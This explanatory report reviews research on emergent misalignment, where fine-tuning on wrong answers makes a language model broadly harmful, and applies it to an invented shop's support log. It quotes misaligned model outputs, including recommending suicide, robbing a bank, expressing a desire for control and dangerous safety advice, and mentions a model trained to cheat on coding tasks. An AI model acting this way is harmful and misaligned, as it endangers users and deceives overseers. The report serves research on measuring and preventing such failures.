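Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs split the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They trained it on pretraining text, so the features did not come from the bad advice.

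The researchers first measured how much each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then took 1,000 features with large increases and added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering. Finally, they kept the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers when added to the original model and suppressed such answers when subtracted from the misaligned models.

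The strongest of the ten features activated mainly on speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. The increase in this feature's activation also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. One that responded to sarcastic fiction was more active after training on obvious errors, and another that responded to understatement was more active after training on subtle errors. The models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

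*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used harmful data from one field to identify a small set of weights, then removed those weights before fine-tuning. This reduced broad misalignment after fine-tuning on data from the same field, and often after fine-tuning on data from another, while removing random weights did not. The result is evidence that misalignment from different datasets has a shared cause. If each dataset had only taught the model separate wrong facts, removing weights identified with one dataset should have had little effect on the misalignment caused by another.

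### How many answers have to be wrong

Every training answer in the experiments above was wrong, compared with 6% in the invented shop's log. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Models gave misaligned answers once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data to cause even mild misalignment.

The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the health advice or code was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the tests. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) likewise reports that changes in a model's internal representations can reveal emergent misalignment during training.

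*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* tested a wider range of mixtures by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law, of which 10% to 90% were correct. Two of its three authors, Ouyang and Jin, work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data to AI developers.

The paper contradicts itself about the results. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data badly damages performance in the trained field but not moral alignment. The results section describes the effect on both as insignificant, and the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in both at 10%. The tables and graphs are a better guide. This table gives the share of harmful answers to questions outside the trained field:

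| Wrong answers in the training data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 50% or less | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models trained on code gave no harmful answers at any mixture. The health table repeats the finance figures line by line, apparently by mistake, so the real health figures are missing. The graphs show noticeable effects in health, finance and law only when about three quarters or more of the data is wrong.

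At the highest error rates, the training did lead to harmful answers. A model trained on obviously bad financial advice told a user to pour water on a pan of burning oil. But the evidence does not support the conclusion's claim that safety drops at 10%. The measured rates of zero are also uncertain, because the test probably had only a few dozen questions. If a model answered 44 questions once each and gave no harmful answers, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 7%.

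The loss of quality at 10% is also hard to interpret. With 10% obvious errors, an automated judge rated 99 of the finance model's answers good or excellent, but only 16 excellent, compared with 89 for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. The study did not fine-tune any model on correct answers alone, so the drop may have occurred because the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own, not because some were wrong.

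The share of wrong answers seems to matter more than their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the openly available model OLMo 3 7B on the wrong advice written for Wang and colleagues' study. A random 5% of the bad career advice, about 295 answers, caused at least as much misalignment as all 5,900. But GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in the finance and law tests after training on 3,000 wrong answers mixed with 3,000 correct ones. Differences between the two models may explain some of the different results. Still, the shop's 300 scattered slips come with 9,400 correct replies, so its data is more like the mixed set.

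### What correct answers repair and what they hide

Correct data can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to code. In a broader set of tests, some harmful behaviours did not return completely to their original level.

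This quick recovery suggests that the bad data strengthened one tendency over another without erasing what the model had learned about good behaviour. In the shop's log, correct and wrong replies alternate throughout training, so the correct ones should keep counteracting any harmful tendency before it can grow.

*Conditional misalignment* examines models fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary requests, testing them with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. Some misalignment remained with the instruction even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

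The data in another of their experiments was more like a support log, because the good and bad examples had the same form. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a user wrote about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. An evaluator testing the shop's model on unrelated prompts should therefore write some of them in the style of support tickets, or mention refunds and warranties in passing.

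### Which bad answers do the most harm

Paulo and colleagues also asked whether all bad advice contributes equally. For each training example, they estimated how far learning it would push the model toward misaligned answers. A simple version of their score compares two gradients:

influence ≈ cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the gradient toward misaligned answers

A score near 1 means a training step on the example also makes misaligned answers more likely, while a negative score means it makes them less likely. The main version of the score also accounted for how the model's weights interact.

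The scores were checked by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each condition. After training on all the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%.

The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these properties explained only part of their influence. Influence scores also differed between models. For advice about cars, scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education the correlation was sometimes negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A company therefore could not rely on another model's scores to find the most dangerous replies in its log.

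More openly harmful training data does not necessarily cause more misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on four kinds of bad data. Models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 21.7% of the time, compared with 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for dangerous advice about extreme sports, which was the most openly harmful of the four. Insecure code, the least openly harmful, had almost no effect.

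### Invention before malice

A model might become careless or start inventing facts before it becomes broadly misaligned. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for this sequence in *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop study that shares its main title with the paper by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical answers in three versions: normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned. After every second training step, an automated judge rated the model's tendencies to invent facts and to be malicious, each from 0 to 100.

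When the model was fine-tuned on misaligned medical answers, its invention score rose from the second step. Malice appeared at steps 14 to 16, which was 3% to 4% of the way through training. By step 20, the malice score was 31 with the mild version of the answers and 47 with the strong version. With normal data, the invention and malice scores both stayed near zero.

The researchers report that invention came before malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, but their own figures for when each tendency began are only about 12 to 14 steps apart. The longer interval may refer to a different point on the curves. The order is therefore better established than the length of the delay. The order is also unsurprising, because a wrong medical answer already contains a made-up claim, whereas malice toward people in unrelated situations is further from the training data.

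In mathematics, the invention score rose above 60 while malice stayed below 1. A misread date or a mistyped order number is more like a wrong calculation than like dangerous medical advice, so this result suggests that invention is the likelier risk for a support model. This may not apply to every model, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers about mathematics made GPT-4o about as misaligned as wrong advice in other fields.

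### The persona account

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through the characters a language model learns to represent. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, including experts, liars, satirists and villains, and a model has to represent their differences to predict what each would write next. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant most of the time.

A helpful assistant would be unlikely to give the bad advice in the fine-tuning data, while a reckless or malicious character would be more likely to give it. Gradient descent strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable, which can include the features of such a character. The character also has tendencies that never appear in the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on bad car advice may recommend robbing a bank.

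Edward Turner's experiments suggest why the model does not learn to be malicious only about cars. In them, general misalignment gave a lower training loss than misalignment confined to one subject. Turner's explanation is that narrow misalignment needs a mechanism that recognises the subject, and this mechanism sometimes fails. Suppose that general misalignment gives a loss of 1.0 per training example. Narrow misalignment gives a loss of 0.9 when the model recognises the subject, but 20 when it does not, because the model then acts as a helpful assistant and assigns the bad answer a very low probability. If recognition fails once in 100 examples, the total loss is 109.1 for narrow misalignment and 100 for general misalignment.

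*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides some indirect support. It tested 29 learning schedules on one model and one field, and none improved general behaviour while keeping training loss similar or lower.

The account also explains why training on legitimate requests for insecure code did so little harm, since a helpful teacher would answer them the same way. But according to *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 models trained on such requests still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question included similar wording about preparing a class.

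### What a 6% error rate suggests about the writer

If fine-tuning strengthens the character that best explains the training answers, the error rate should matter a great deal. The following calculation is a deliberate simplification and does not come from any of these studies. Suppose that the model treats the whole log as the work of one writer, who makes mistakes independently at a fixed rate e. The probability that this writer gets 6 particular replies out of 100 wrong and the other 94 right is

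e⁶ × (1 − e)⁹⁴

Dividing the result for one writer by the result for another shows which of them explains the log better. For writers with error rates of 10% and 1%, the ratio is

(0.10/0.01)⁶ × (0.90/0.99)⁹⁴ ≈ 130

The log is therefore about 130 times more probable if the writer makes mistakes 10% of the time than if the rate is 1%. It is more than 10⁸⁴ times more probable if the writer has a 5% error rate than if the writer is a saboteur who gives wrong answers 90% of the time, because such a saboteur would be very unlikely to write 94 correct replies. On this reasoning, scattered mistakes should make the model mildly careless, with an error rate of about 6%, but not malicious.

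The same formula applies to the original experiments. If all 100 answers are wrong, the writer with the 90% error rate would be about 10¹²⁵ times more likely to produce them than the other writer.

But the calculation gives the wrong prediction for the mixtures. With 25 wrong answers in 100, the writer with a 5% error rate is still the better explanation by a factor of about 10⁴², yet GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of its health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature rose when 5% of the advice was wrong, which is even harder to reconcile with the calculation.

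One possible reason is that a model does not have to settle on a single writer. Suppose that it can answer each ticket either as a careful agent who is wrong 1% of the time or as a saboteur who is wrong 90% of the time. To match an overall error rate of 6%, it would use the saboteur for a share w of its replies, where

0.01 × (1 − w) + 0.90 × w = 0.06

This gives a w of about 5.6%. A small share of wrong answers could then strengthen a malicious character slightly, without making it dominant. Wang and colleagues found something similar at 5%, when the feature was more active but the model's answers still passed the tests.

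The number of errors in the log fits a careless agent with a 6% error rate as well as it fits this mixture, but the content of the errors can distinguish the two. Suppose 90% of a malicious agent's mistakes hurt the customer, compared with 50% of a careless agent's. If all six mistakes hurt the customer, that outcome is 34 times as likely under malice as under carelessness. If three hurt the customer and three are harmless or helpful, the outcome is 21 times as likely under carelessness.

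Wang and colleagues' mixtures with 5% bad answers contained 300 of them, the same number as the shop's scattered slips. But those 300 were insecure code or wrong health advice, nearly all of it potentially harmful to the user. A wrong tracking link or a misread date is much weaker evidence of the writer's intentions. The feature may also respond to something broader than malice, because its activation rose in a model that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks, and that model gave no misaligned answers in their main test.

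Gradient descent does not compare writers in this way, and it may be harder to strengthen a careless but well-meaning character than an openly bad one. The calculation therefore suggests that scattered slips are unlikely to make a model malicious, but the 5% result is a reason to measure the model's internal features as well as its answers.

### Odd but harmless data

Some researchers doubt that these results require a malicious persona. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets of strange but harmless answers. The answers in one expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences, and those in the other repeatedly mentioned excrement. Training on the first led to misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, and training on the second 4.52%. Unusual training data may simply weaken a model's earlier safety training, whether or not the data contains bad advice.

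Comparisons with correct data answer part of this objection. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts, which had almost no effect. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain the misalignment. But the good answers are also ordinary, so this comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from the strangeness of the bad answers. Strange data could fully explain a misalignment rate of about 5%, but it is less likely to fully explain the 45% that Paulo and colleagues found, although they used a different model and judge.

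Supporters of the persona account could reply that someone who mentions excrement in every answer also resembles a badly behaved character. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to disprove, because almost any odd dataset could suggest some kind of bad character.

The dispute matters less for scattered errors. A polite, relevant reply with one wrong date is neither strange nor malicious, so both explanations predict that training on such replies does little harm to a model's general behaviour.

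### How broad the effect really is

Measured rates of misalignment also depend heavily on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues varied the judge and the exact cut-off used to score the same set of answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argue that the usual tests also count behaviour that isn't emergent misalignment. A model trained on risky financial advice may give more of it when asked about finance, which is what it was trained to do. It may also bring up risky investments in response to an open question such as "What is your wish?", which Hao and Andrews regard as overfitting. They reserve the term emergent misalignment for a general change of character, such as hostility to people whatever the subject. When they told the judge to count only this kind of change, the rates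 fell.

Jan Betley replied that he had checked the original scoring by hand for GPT-4o. He thinks miscounting is a bigger problem for comparing the effect's strength between models than for establishing that the effect exists. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the usual method does not measure breadth directly. But they found that the answers of models trained on bad medical advice did not tend toward medicine, so that training topic, at least, was not simply carrying over into the answers.

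Domingues and colleagues tried to solve the problem by excluding test questions from the trained field and scoring eight behaviours separately. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

An increase from 10% to 28%, for example, gives a shift of 0.2. These are the average results for five of the eight models:

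| Model | All behaviours | Invention | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

In seven of the eight models, invention rose more than dangerous content, although the difference in Qwen3.8-27B was negligible. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least overall. That may be a sign of progress, but Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its errors may reflect that loss.

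The standard eight questions from Betley and colleagues' study missed some of these changes. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to them but shifted toward discrimination by 0.18. Models trained on one set of wrong mathematical answers also scored zero, despite a shift of 0.31 toward deception. A model that gives no misaligned answers on a short test may therefore still have a narrower tendency, such as one toward deception.

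Hao and Andrews also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five common datasets with no deliberate bad advice. One consisted of customer-support questions and answers, which makes the study especially relevant to the shop. They found traces of emergent misalignment only after training on the finance and fiction datasets.

The support model still gave at least one dangerous answer. When a user asked whether it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, it replied "Unquestionably!" The researchers attributed this to a lack of knowledge and did not count it as emergent misalignment. The small model may have known too little about electricity, but the reply's cheerful certainty is typical of customer support.

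## Errors written by people and evidence from practice

Wang and colleagues also looked beyond synthetic bad advice, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed answers and code that people had written.

### Flawed answers and code from people

The researchers paired three flawed datasets with better ones of the same type:

| Material | Flawed set | Better set |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5,039 low-quality answers | 3,516 high-quality answers |
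| General questions | 1,876 broken or rule-breaking items | 6,000 ordinary items |
| Code from real projects | 6,000 functions with security holes | 6,000 secure functions |

The mathematics answers most resemble everyday mistakes. The flawed general questions are a poor test of wrong answers because they had other problems, such as an answer that referred to a graph the model could not see or a question that broke OpenAI's content policy. GPT-4o wrote the missing requests for the code and helped select the functions it judged most insecure, so it could evidently recognise many of the flaws. The researchers also trained models on four ordinary sets of mathematics and code.

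After only 5 to 10 training steps, some models gave misaligned answers at moderate to high rates, but their rate of incoherence rose along with misalignment. The researchers then set a limit on incoherence of 5%, or 15% by a looser definition. Among models within the limit, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

The flawed sets led to only slightly more misalignment than the better ones, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was strongly active after training on synthetic bad advice but barely active here. The answers also tended to be more odd than malicious. To keep a neighbour off the lawn, one model trained on ordinary Python functions suggested a polite request, then a sign, and finally urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". That model gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time.

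Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was a mismatch between the human text and GPT-4o's own way of writing. Xiang and colleagues had earlier found that models trained with reinforcement learning perform poorly after fine-tuning on "off-policy" text, meaning text that comes from a source other than the model being trained. A possible reason is that cross-entropy loss penalizes an unusual turn of phrase as heavily as an equally improbable wrong number, so human text can change a model a great deal even when every fact is right.

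To explore this idea, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in four datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were hard to notice, but models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. This result supports the off-policy explanation, although GPT-4o may also have corrected some errors as it rewrote.

A weakness of the result below 1% is that incoherence appeared so early that some models within the incoherence limit may have had very little training. Wang and colleagues do not rule out true emergent misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious or the model has had no prior reinforcement learning.

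The results still give reason to think that training on the invented shop's log would not make a model malicious. The flawed sets contained far more bad examples than a log with 6% errors, yet they did little more harm than the better sets. But the tests looked for harmful intent and incoherence, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would become careless or make things up.

### A model that was already misaligned

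Wang and colleagues saw a different pattern in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the test prompts were misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with a personal problem. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions.

Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the misalignment rate to as much as three times its original level. The answers stayed coherent, and the harmful ones were still mostly of the same kinds. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by a language model left the rate about the same or lowered it.

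Fine-tuning on the human data had therefore amplified a fault that was not in the data. The researchers point to earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but they did not investigate the cause or test whether other slightly misaligned models react this way. If the shop's model gave harmful answers after fine-tuning, that alone would not show that the 600 errors caused them. An evaluator would also need to know how often the model gave such answers before fine-tuning.

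### Models trained on support conversations

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, developed a support model at ByteDance. In one comparison, they fine-tuned a model only on human agents' replies. This appears to have raised the rate of risky statements from 31.1% to 39.5% and the rate of hallucinations (invented or misapplied information) from 23.7% to 28.1%. Each rate comes from 1,000 difficult test conversations. The paper does not name the starting model for this test, so the lower rates are for the model that matching figures elsewhere in the paper suggest was used.

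Wrong replies in the human data may have contributed, since Gao and colleagues describe that data as very noisy. But risky statements include promises the company cannot guarantee and false claims about the speaker's identity or authority. A model can make such a statement by repeating something that was right when a human agent said it, as with the storage-quota reply in the Purdue log.

Models can also hallucinate more when people did not write the training answers. Gao and colleagues trained another version on answers that language models had written using strategies drawn from the best human agents. Risky statements fell to 11.1%, but hallucinations rose to 43.9%.

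Stoianov and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of unreliable operator replies. In their bank's referral programme, they trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for statements supported by the evidence it had looked up and for covering the claims in the human operator's reply. They rewarded one version for covering any of the operator's claims, and another only for covering claims that an automated checker had verified. An automated judge flagged hallucinations or broken response rules in 39.1% of the first version's text answers and 32.5% of the second's.

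Both models gave a text answer in 81.2% of the 500 test conversations, so the second model's improvement did not come from answering less often. The second model addressed the customer's need slightly less often, in 68.3% of conversations compared with 72.6% for the first. Many of the unverified claims were probably correct, so the result fits the example of the delivery dates, in which a model trained on accurate replies learns to make things up.

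In a second comparison, Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 answer real support conversations, then trained a smaller model on its answers, some of which were flawed. The judge flagged 19.5% of the smaller model's text answers. When the researchers removed flagged answers from the training data, the share fell to 13.6%. Flawed training answers were therefore part of the problem, but most of it remained after filtering. The same kind of judge selected the training answers and scored the model, which may exaggerate the improvement. The model trained on the filtered data also gave text answers less often, 60.2% of the time instead of 70.5%.

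Cleaning human replies proved harder. Stoianov and colleagues had a language model rewrite operators' replies using only supported claims, then fine-tuned on the results. The trained model addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of conversations, down from 89.0% before training. They suggest that removing unsupported claims can leave a reply accurate but incomplete. A fair comparison for a log with errors would require replacing each wrong statement with the right one, because deleting it creates a different flaw.

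Neither study is a controlled test of human mistakes in support logs. Neither compared training on the original replies with training on corrected ones, or tested the models on unrelated subjects.

### What a matched comparison can reveal

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of training on two groups of posts from Twitter/X. The "junk" posts were short and popular, and the control posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. The study therefore tested trivial content, not factual errors. The researchers continued the pretraining of four language models on equal amounts of text from each group or on mixtures, then trained every model on the same 5,000 instructions.

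These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test | Original model | Control posts only | 20% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 57.2 |
| Using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy questionnaire (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 75.7 |

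Without the control model, the junk posts would seem to have raised the psychopathy score by 73.5 points. The control posts alone raised it by 37.5, about half as much. A company that compared its support model only with the original could make the same mistake.

The long-text test comes close to measuring carelessness, because the model has to find and combine information in its input. Models trained on junk posts also skipped steps in their reasoning more often. So human text might make a model careless even if it contains no false statements. But the junk posts were short, which may itself have made the models worse at handling long texts. When Xing and colleagues instead had a language model sort posts by quality, the long-text score fell only from 93.8 with good posts to 86.2 with junk. In the main comparison, a 20% share of junk made almost no difference on any of the four tests in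 the table.

### Unknown error rates

The quality of a corrected support log depends on how well its errors were found, and organisations can be badly wrong about how often their staff make mistakes. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 calls to the country's tax agency and asked general questions. Agents answered correctly 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. The agency had reported accuracy and call quality rates of over 87% since 2019. The office's 2017 audit, *Call Centres*, had found that agents gave wrong answers almost 30% of the time, well above the error rate in the agency's own tests.

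Part of the gap comes from the mix of questions. Only about 20% of the calls that agents answered were general, while the rest concerned the caller's own account. In a sample of recorded calls about individual taxes, agents were right on 50% of general questions and 93% of account questions. Weighting the two gives

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 93% = 84.4%

Agents can therefore be 84% accurate overall and still get one type of question wrong half the time, much as the shop's error rate is 6% overall but 67% among refund tickets. The sample had only 51 calls in each area, so these percentages are rough. For business taxes, agents did slightly better on general questions than on account questions.

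When general questions have the higher error rate, the errors are concentrated in the answers a model is most likely to spread. A wrong eligibility rule can affect everyone who asks about it, whereas a wrong account balance matters to one customer. However, the audit does not report how often agents made the same mistake, and that frequency largely determines whether a model would learn the mistake as a rule.

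The agency's own quality reviews also missed errors. Its reviewers rated every sampled business-tax call accurate and complete, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada judged 90% of those calls accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer marked a call accurate after assessing a single answer, although the others were wrong. A search for false statements would not find incomplete replies. If half the replies in a log omit a necessary step, a model trained on that log can learn the omission as normal practice.

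Agents had little incentive to be thorough. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of their performance score, compared with 45% for keeping to the schedule and handling calls quickly. These incentives could produce mistakes with a common style, which would be less independent than the scattered errors in most experiments.

In a test on 100 examples, the automated checker that Stoianov and colleagues used found 90% of the gaps in the evidence, but about a third of the items it flagged were false alarms. It also could not reliably tell an operator's mistake from a correct statement whose source was missing, so correcting everything it flagged would introduce new errors into the log.

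### Errors in live use

A company can count a support model's mistakes after launch without learning where they came from. Expert reviewers found errors in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations by Stoianov and colleagues' deployed system. Such errors can come from the training data, the original model, the instructions or the documents the system looks up. If the shop's model gave a customer a 30-day limit for refunds, the error might have come from training on the 200 wrong replies or from an old web page.

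Some scattered slips would be easier to trace. If the model gave out a wrong tracking link that appeared in only one training ticket, that ticket would be the likely source. Mistakes caused by carelessness may not be traceable this way, because they need not match any in the log.

Live conversations are an even weaker test for broad misalignment. Customers rarely ask a shop for medical advice, so reviewers would have few chances to notice a harmful answer. Separate tests on unrelated subjects can miss the misalignment too. *Conditional misalignment* found that it may appear only when a prompt resembles the training data.

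## Training methods that resist wrong labels

Checking every reply in a large log is slow, and the Canadian audits suggest that reviewers miss many errors. Researchers have therefore developed training methods intended to help a model learn the correct pattern even when wrong labels remain in the data. Each method relies on wrong labels differing from correct ones in a particular way. If they don't differ in that way, the method can reinforce the errors it was designed to suppress.

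### Correcting for known error rates

If someone knows how often each true answer turns into each wrong one, training can allow for it. A noise-transition matrix T lists these rates. The entry T_ij is the probability that an example whose true answer is i has the label j. As Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, recount, Natarajan and colleagues proposed this kind of correction for two classes in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended it to many. In the version called forward correction, the model predicts the true answer, and the loss uses the matrix to work out how probable that makes the given label j:

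loss = −ln Σ_i p(i | input) × T_ij

Suppose that, according to the matrix for the invented shop's refund tickets, agents turn a true "14 days" into "30 days" two thirds of the time and never make the opposite mistake. If the model gives "14 days" a probability of 1, applying the matrix yields a prediction of "30 days" in 67% of replies and "14 days" in 33%, which matches the log. Training therefore leads to the current rule, even though most of the labels are wrong.

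But a matrix that assumes the replies contain no errors fits the tickets just as well. The model then gives 30 days a probability of 0.67, as it does with ordinary training. The tickets don't show which matrix is right, so whoever fills it in must already know the refund rule and could correct the replies instead.

Researchers usually have to estimate the matrix from noisy data. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues with 40% class-dependent noise, forward correction raised accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from 80.1% to 83.6%, but lowered it on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from 42.7% to 34.4%. Part of the reason is probably errors in estimating the matrix, which has 9,900 separate rates for 100 classes. Free-text replies have no fixed list of classes from which to build such a matrix.

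### One reliability score for each annotator

A simpler correction needs only one number per annotator. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among K possible answers:

P(label y from annotator i) = β_i × p(y | input) + (1 − β_i)/K

The reliability β_i runs from 0 to 1, and the method learns it along with the model's weights. No one has to supply correct labels. Compared with cross-entropy, a label keeps this fraction of its usual pull on the model:

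β_i × p / (β_i × p + (1 − β_i)/K)

The method discounts labels that the model considers unlikely, especially those from unreliable annotators. With ten possible answers, a label the model gives a probability of 0.01 keeps 83% of its influence on training if the annotator's reliability is 0.98, but only 29% if it is 0.8. A label with a probability of 0.9 keeps at least 97% in both cases.

It also works when each example has only one label, as support tickets normally do. It raised the accuracy of a model with 250 million weights from 84.7% to 92.4% on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. It made almost no difference on comments labelled by trained raters who were similar to one another in quality. The researchers had built the training sets from the workers who agreed least and most with the reference labels, so the gains would probably be smaller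 with an ordinary mix of workers.

They also simulated three annotators, one of whom was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. For the largest model, the average gain was 17.3 points with random errors and 4.8 with systematic ones. That difference is misleading because most of it comes from a dataset with only two possible answers. Random and systematic errors should be identical there, since only one wrong answer is possible, but ordinary training scored 26.3% with the random errors and 75.6% with the systematic ones. The systematic version therefore probably contained fewer errors. On the three datasets with four or five possible answers, the average gain was similar for both types, at 7.4 points with random errors and 6.9 with systematic ones.

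The basic method gives each annotator a single reliability across all subjects, which limits its use for the shop's agent with the sign-off. If the agent wrote 100 wrong warranty replies and 400 correct replies about other things, the reliability would be about 0.8, and training would discount the agent's surprising replies on all subjects. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested a version with a separate reliability for each annotator on each task. That version could isolate the warranty replies if someone first sorted the tickets by topic. Neither version would help with the refunds if agents throughout the team quoted the old rule, because no agent would stand out. Both versions also require a fixed list of possible answers.

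### Losses that discount surprising labels

Robust losses need no information about who made the errors. They replace cross-entropy with a formula that pulls less strongly toward improbable labels. The best-known example, generalized cross-entropy, dates from 2018:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes cross-entropy. At q = 1 it becomes 1 − p, which researchers call mean absolute error.

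The slope of this loss has size p^(q − 1), compared with 1/p for cross-entropy, so a label has p^q times the effect on training that it would have under cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a label to which the model assigns probability 0.9 keeps 93% of that effect, one at 0.5 keeps 62%, and one at 0.01 keeps about 4%. Early in training, the model learns to assign low probability to most scattered wrong labels, so those labels lose nearly all their influence.

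Mean absolute error has a stronger guarantee against uniform noise. If there are c classes, the losses for all the possible labels of one input always add up to c − 1. With a noise rate of τ, the expected loss on that input is

(1 − τ) × L_true + τ/(c − 1) × (c − 1 − L_true) = (1 − τc/(c − 1)) × L_true + τ

where L_true is the loss for the true label. The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same model remains the best one as long as τ is below (c − 1)/c, the limit that Priebe and colleagues also found. The drawback is slow learning. Correct labels also start out improbable, and mean absolute error gives them little pull. Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the two.

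Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, compared many such formulas. Their own, called BQF, adds a comparison between the labelled class and each of the others. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, as percentages of new pictures classified correctly:

| Labels | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | BQF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
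| 40% random noise | 58.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |
| 40% class-dependent noise | 73.6 | 72.8 | 81.1 |
| Human errors ("Worst" set) | 61.8 | 75.3 | 81.8 |

Generalized cross-entropy improved accuracy by 24 points when the label errors were random, but not at all when they depended on the class. BQF did better with both kinds of error, but on a million clothing photographs with labels from shopping websites, it reached only 69.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for cross-entropy.

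The refund tickets show how a robust loss can backfire. With cross-entropy, the model gives 30 days a probability of 0.67, matching the log. With generalized cross-entropy, the best probabilities for tickets that the model treats alike are proportional to

(number of replies with that answer)^(1/(1 − q))

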